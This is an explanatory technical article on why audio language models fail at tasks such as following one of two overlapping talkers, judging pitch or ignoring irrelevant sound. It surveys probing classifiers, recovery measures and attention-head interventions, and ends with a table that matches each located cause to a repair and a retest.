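Suppose a woman says "nine" while a man says "five", and three models asked for the woman's number all answer "five". The tester makes more recordings like this, balancing which voice is louder and who says which number. These invented scores are percentages of correct answers, and guessing between the two numbers would give 50%.

| Test | Model A | Model B | Model C |
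|---|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 50 | 51 | 49 |
| Noise suppression off | 88 | 52 | 50 |
| Classifier on the encoder's output, suppression off | 93 | 53 | 91 |
| Written transcript naming each talker | 98 | 97 | 98 |
| Suppression off, model first writes down what each person says | 89 | 52 | 84 |

Model A's noise suppressor had been removing the quieter voice, which was the woman's half the time. Model B's encoder apparently does not preserve which voice said which number, at least not in a form the classifier can find. Model C's encoder does preserve this information, and its language model answers correctly from a transcript, so the fault is in how the language model uses the sound. Asking the model for both people's words before the answer mostly fixes it.

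### SonicBench and what classifiers can prove

*SonicBench*, published in January 2026, applied the encoder test to basic properties of sound. Its 2,400 questions cover 12 properties, including pitch, loudness, duration and direction. Half ask about a single clip, for example whether its pitch is high or low, and half ask the model to compare two clips. Every question has two possible answers, and the differences are large enough for people to hear easily.

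Three listeners, who heard each clip three times, averaged 91% on a sample of the questions. About half of the 36 systems scored close to 50%, and the best, Qwen3-Omni, scored 72%. No model exceeded 60% on direction or distance. People were also more accurate when comparing sounds than when judging one alone (97% against 77% for loudness), but the models did not consistently show this advantage.

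The researchers then froze the encoders of eight models and trained small classifiers on their output. The classifiers reached an overall accuracy of at least 60% for every encoder, while most of the complete models scored around 50%. The exceptions were Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni, which did at least as well as the classifiers trained on their encoders' output. The researchers conclude that the main bottleneck comes after the encoder.

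The evidence is much stronger for the average across properties than for any single property. Each classifier was trained on 50 questions and tested on 50 others, so a score of 60% has a 95% interval of about ±14 points. The classifiers also had an advantage over the models, because their labelled examples showed where the boundary between "high" and "low" pitch lies, while the models had only the question. Giving the models a few worked examples would make the comparison fairer.

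A successful classifier shows that the encoder's output contains something that predicts the answer, but the language model may not use that information, and the classifier may not have relied on the intended property. For instance, if an encoder takes in only one channel, a classifier that seems to detect direction is presumably using a side effect such as a change in sound level.

Two controls help in interpreting the classifier's accuracy. One is to train it on shuffled labels, which should reduce its accuracy to chance. The other is to train it on the output of an encoder with random weights, which shows how much it can learn without the encoder's training. Peng and Nuchged (2026) used both in *Represented but Ignored*. On one collection of emotional speech, the classifier did worse with the encoder of Microsoft's Phi-4 than with the same encoder given random weights, which is good evidence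 that the trained encoder loses most of the information about emotion.

A failed classifier is weaker evidence, because the information may be there in a form that a simple rule cannot extract. For example, in *Where Does the Sound Go?* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a classifier on the output of the WavTokenizer encoder identified 25% of spoken commands, but the complete model built on that encoder identified 47%.

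### Following the information past the encoder

Testers with access to a model's internals can train classifiers at later stages too. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) found that the adapter, an obvious place to look for the failure, rearranged information about how something was said but didn't destroy it. In two models, classifiers trained on the adapter's output did almost as well as those trained on the encoder's best layer.

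Jo and colleagues built small audio language models with five different encoders and the same language model. Whisper encoders, which were trained on transcription, did best even at recognising emotion and describing sounds, so switching to encoders trained to reproduce the whole waveform did not help. A classifier using the larger Whisper encoder identified musical instruments with 97% accuracy, but the complete model chose the right letter from a list only 14% of the time. Information about the instrument was still available in the language model's last layer.

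The researchers then retrained only the part of the output that produces the answer letters, at most about 26,000 parameters. Accuracy rose by 30 to 42 percentage points on average, depending on the encoder. However, the retrained part is in effect another classifier, so the gain shows that the information reaches this part of the model more than it shows how to repair a model. The models also had no training on music tasks, which probably made the gap for instruments unusually large.

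Peng and Nuchged looked for the same kind of failure in four released models. They used recordings in which the words were the same but the tone of voice differed, such as a sentence spoken as a question or as a statement. They compared the models' scores with the transcript alone, with the audio, and with the transcript plus a written description of the tone:

recovery = (audio − transcript alone) ÷ (transcript with description − transcript alone).

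If the scores were 40%, 55% and 90%, the audio would have recovered 30% of the possible improvement. One model, DeSTA2.5-Audio, recovered none of it on questions and statements. It called every clip a statement unless the description was written out, although its internal state separated the two perfectly. In seven of eleven combinations of model and recordings, the model represented the tone correctly but did not fully use it.

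Pushing Qwen2.5-Omni's internal state towards the answer "angry" raised the share of angry clips it recognised from 37% to 100%, but a strong enough push also made models label some neutral clips as angry. This shows that the internal state affects the answer, but pushing it would be a poor way to fix the model.

*Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) found that models retrieve most of the audio information they need at the last position before the answer. Together, these results suggest that failures on many questions about tone and sound quality are more likely to arise from how the language model uses sound than from the encoder. None of these studies tested competing talkers, for which the encoder may matter more.

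### Sound that should not matter

Models can also fail by using sound they should ignore. In *Selective Listening*, Sun, Gao and colleagues (October 2026) gave four audio language models written multiple-choice problems along with an unrelated clip of environmental sound or five seconds of unrelated speech. With environmental sound, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's accuracy on one set of 14,042 problems rose only from 67.4% to 67.6%, but 16% of its answers changed: 817 from right to wrong, 840 from wrong to right and 598 from one wrong answer to another.

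Across the models and problem sets, between 9% and 41% of answers changed, and speech always changed more answers than environmental sound did. Phi-4's accuracy also fell by 6 to 8 points.

Some of these changes probably had nothing to do with the sound. When the researchers removed the audio from one set of science problems, 3.6% of Qwen's answers still differed from the original text-only run, whichever kind of sound they had removed. Another model, Voxtral, chooses its words partly at random, so its answers can change even when the input is the same. Running the text-only problems twice would show how many answers change without any sound.

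Sun and colleagues then reduced the influence of the audio by multiplying the output of one late encoder layer by 0.25 (0.1 for Phi-4). In all 16 combinations of model, problem set and sound, fewer answers changed, though the drop was often small for Phi-4 and Voxtral. For Qwen on the large problem set with environmental sound, the share of answers that changed fell from 16.1% to 12.6%. But the same damping raised Qwen's word error rate from 17.7% to 98.6% when it transcribed speech, so the layer also carries information that the model needs for transcription.

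The proposed solution is to apply the damping only when the instruction contains no word such as "listen", "audio" or "transcribe". On 240 test requests, this rule was right half the time. It left the audio at full strength for all 40 requests that explicitly asked for it, but also for all 40 that mentioned it only to say it wasn't needed. It wrongly damped the audio for all 80 requests that needed it without using one of those words, as "What is she upset about?" would.

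Using the same rule to remove the audio worked better than damping on the written problems. On the science problems with environmental sound, removal left 3.6% of answers changed, compared with 7.0% for damping, and took about half the time. Both methods would fail on the 80 requests that the rule missed.

### The likeness to human distraction

People are also distracted by sound they are trying to ignore. In the irrelevant-speech effect, people remember the order of written items less well while speech plays, even when told to ignore it (Leist, Lachmann and colleagues, 2022, *Irrelevant speech impairs serial recall of verbal but not spatial items*). Errors can rise by up to 50%, according to *Hemispheric specialization in selective attention and short-term memory*. *Task-specific auditory distraction in serial recall and mental arithmetic* cites studies that found the effect even when the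 sound was unintelligible, as with unfamiliar languages, reversed speech and random tones.

As with human listeners, telling models to ignore the sound does not solve the problem. In *When Silence Matters*, Li, Lin and Lee (2025) told models to focus on useful information, which helped little. Taking a majority vote among eight answers did help.

The sounds that distract people differ from those that distract models. A sequence like "a b a b" disrupts people's recall much more than "a a a a", and *The phonological store of working memory* describes the effect of unchanging sound as barely detectable. In Li and colleagues' tests, silence disturbed models about as much as steady noise. With five seconds of silence, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B's accuracy on arithmetic problems stayed at 79.15%, but about 10% of its answers switched between right and wrong. Having an audio input therefore seems to affect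 a model, whatever the input contains.

Loudness may also affect models and people differently. Li and colleagues found that raising the overall level of the noise did more harm to models, whereas *Irrelevant music* reports that sounds of varying loudness disrupt people's recall no more than sounds of constant loudness. The comparison is loose, because a change in overall level is not the same as variation in loudness within a sound.

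The tasks also differ. The effect of changing sound on people depends on their having to keep items in order, and it disappears when they only have to say which weekday is missing from a list. A model does not have to memorise a written problem, because it can refer back to the text while it answers. *A meta-analysis of the irrelevant speech effect in complex language processing tasks* (Zhang and Li, 2026) is a closer human comparison. It combined 30 studies and found a small effect, which the meaning of the speech explained better than its sound did. A tester could play the unrelated speech backwards to find out whether meaning also matters for models.

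### Heads inherited from the text model

Das investigated how models keep track of speakers. The recordings, from a study published in September 2026, contain six people speaking one after another. When asked what a particular speaker talked about, three audio language models described the right speaker's topic 6 to 16% of the time, less than the 16.7% expected from guessing.

A language model contains many attention heads, units that determine how much each position in the input contributes to another. Das chose 100 heads out of 1,024 or 1,600 and made them attend to one speaker's part of the recording. The models then described that speaker 91 to 99% of the time. The words had therefore reached the language model, which had mostly failed to select the right ones before this change.

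To find out where this ability came from, Das gave text-only models a written version of the task and picked the 100 heads that best followed the requested passage. The same heads steered the audio models to the right speaker 81 to 95% of the time, compared with 13 to 45% for random heads. Of the 100 best heads for audio, 66 to 74 were also among the 100 best for text, compared with about 20 expected by chance. Audio models apparently reuse heads that learned to keep track of passages of text.

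This does not show that a model can find a speaker by voice, because Das gave the heads the location of each speaker's part and the speakers never overlapped. By contrast, Griffith and colleagues built networks that selected a voice from a mixture, using gains at every stage of processing.

Heads picked at random from the 100 audio heads worked nearly as well as the shared ones, so sharing may not be what makes the heads useful. Most of the extra attention came from the prompt and the start of the input rather than from the other speakers, so the intervention was less precise than one might expect from its success rate. Das also ran the models in a compressed form, which may have changed which heads ranked highest.

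### Choosing a repair and testing it again

| Located cause | Remedy | Test to run again |
|---|---|---|
| Input processing removes or alters the target | Turn off or adjust the processing, or keep both channels | The failed test, and the threshold in steady noise |
| Encoder loses the difference between voices | Train it on overlapping speech, or separate the voices first | The classifier with new talkers, then intrusions with two talkers |
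| Language model does not use what the encoder preserves | Train the adapter and language model on questions that need the sound | Recovery, then intrusions and selectivity |
| Language model fails with a perfect transcript | Use a better language model or give it more context | The written version, then the audio |
| Answers depend on the wording | Change the prompt, or train on varied wordings | Several new wordings, with controls |
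| Irrelevant sound changes answers | Leave out audio that the request does not need | Written problems with silence, noise and speech, and requests that need audio without saying so |

After any repair, the tester should also measure the word error rate on clean speech. This measurement would have revealed the damage from permanent damping at once. Users who can reach a model only through a company's service cannot train a classifier on its encoder or retrain its parts, but they can still check the input they send, try a transcript in place of the audio, and vary the instruction. If the model succeeds with the transcript but fails with the audio under every wording they try, they can separate the voices before sending the recording, or send a transcript with the talkers' names instead.
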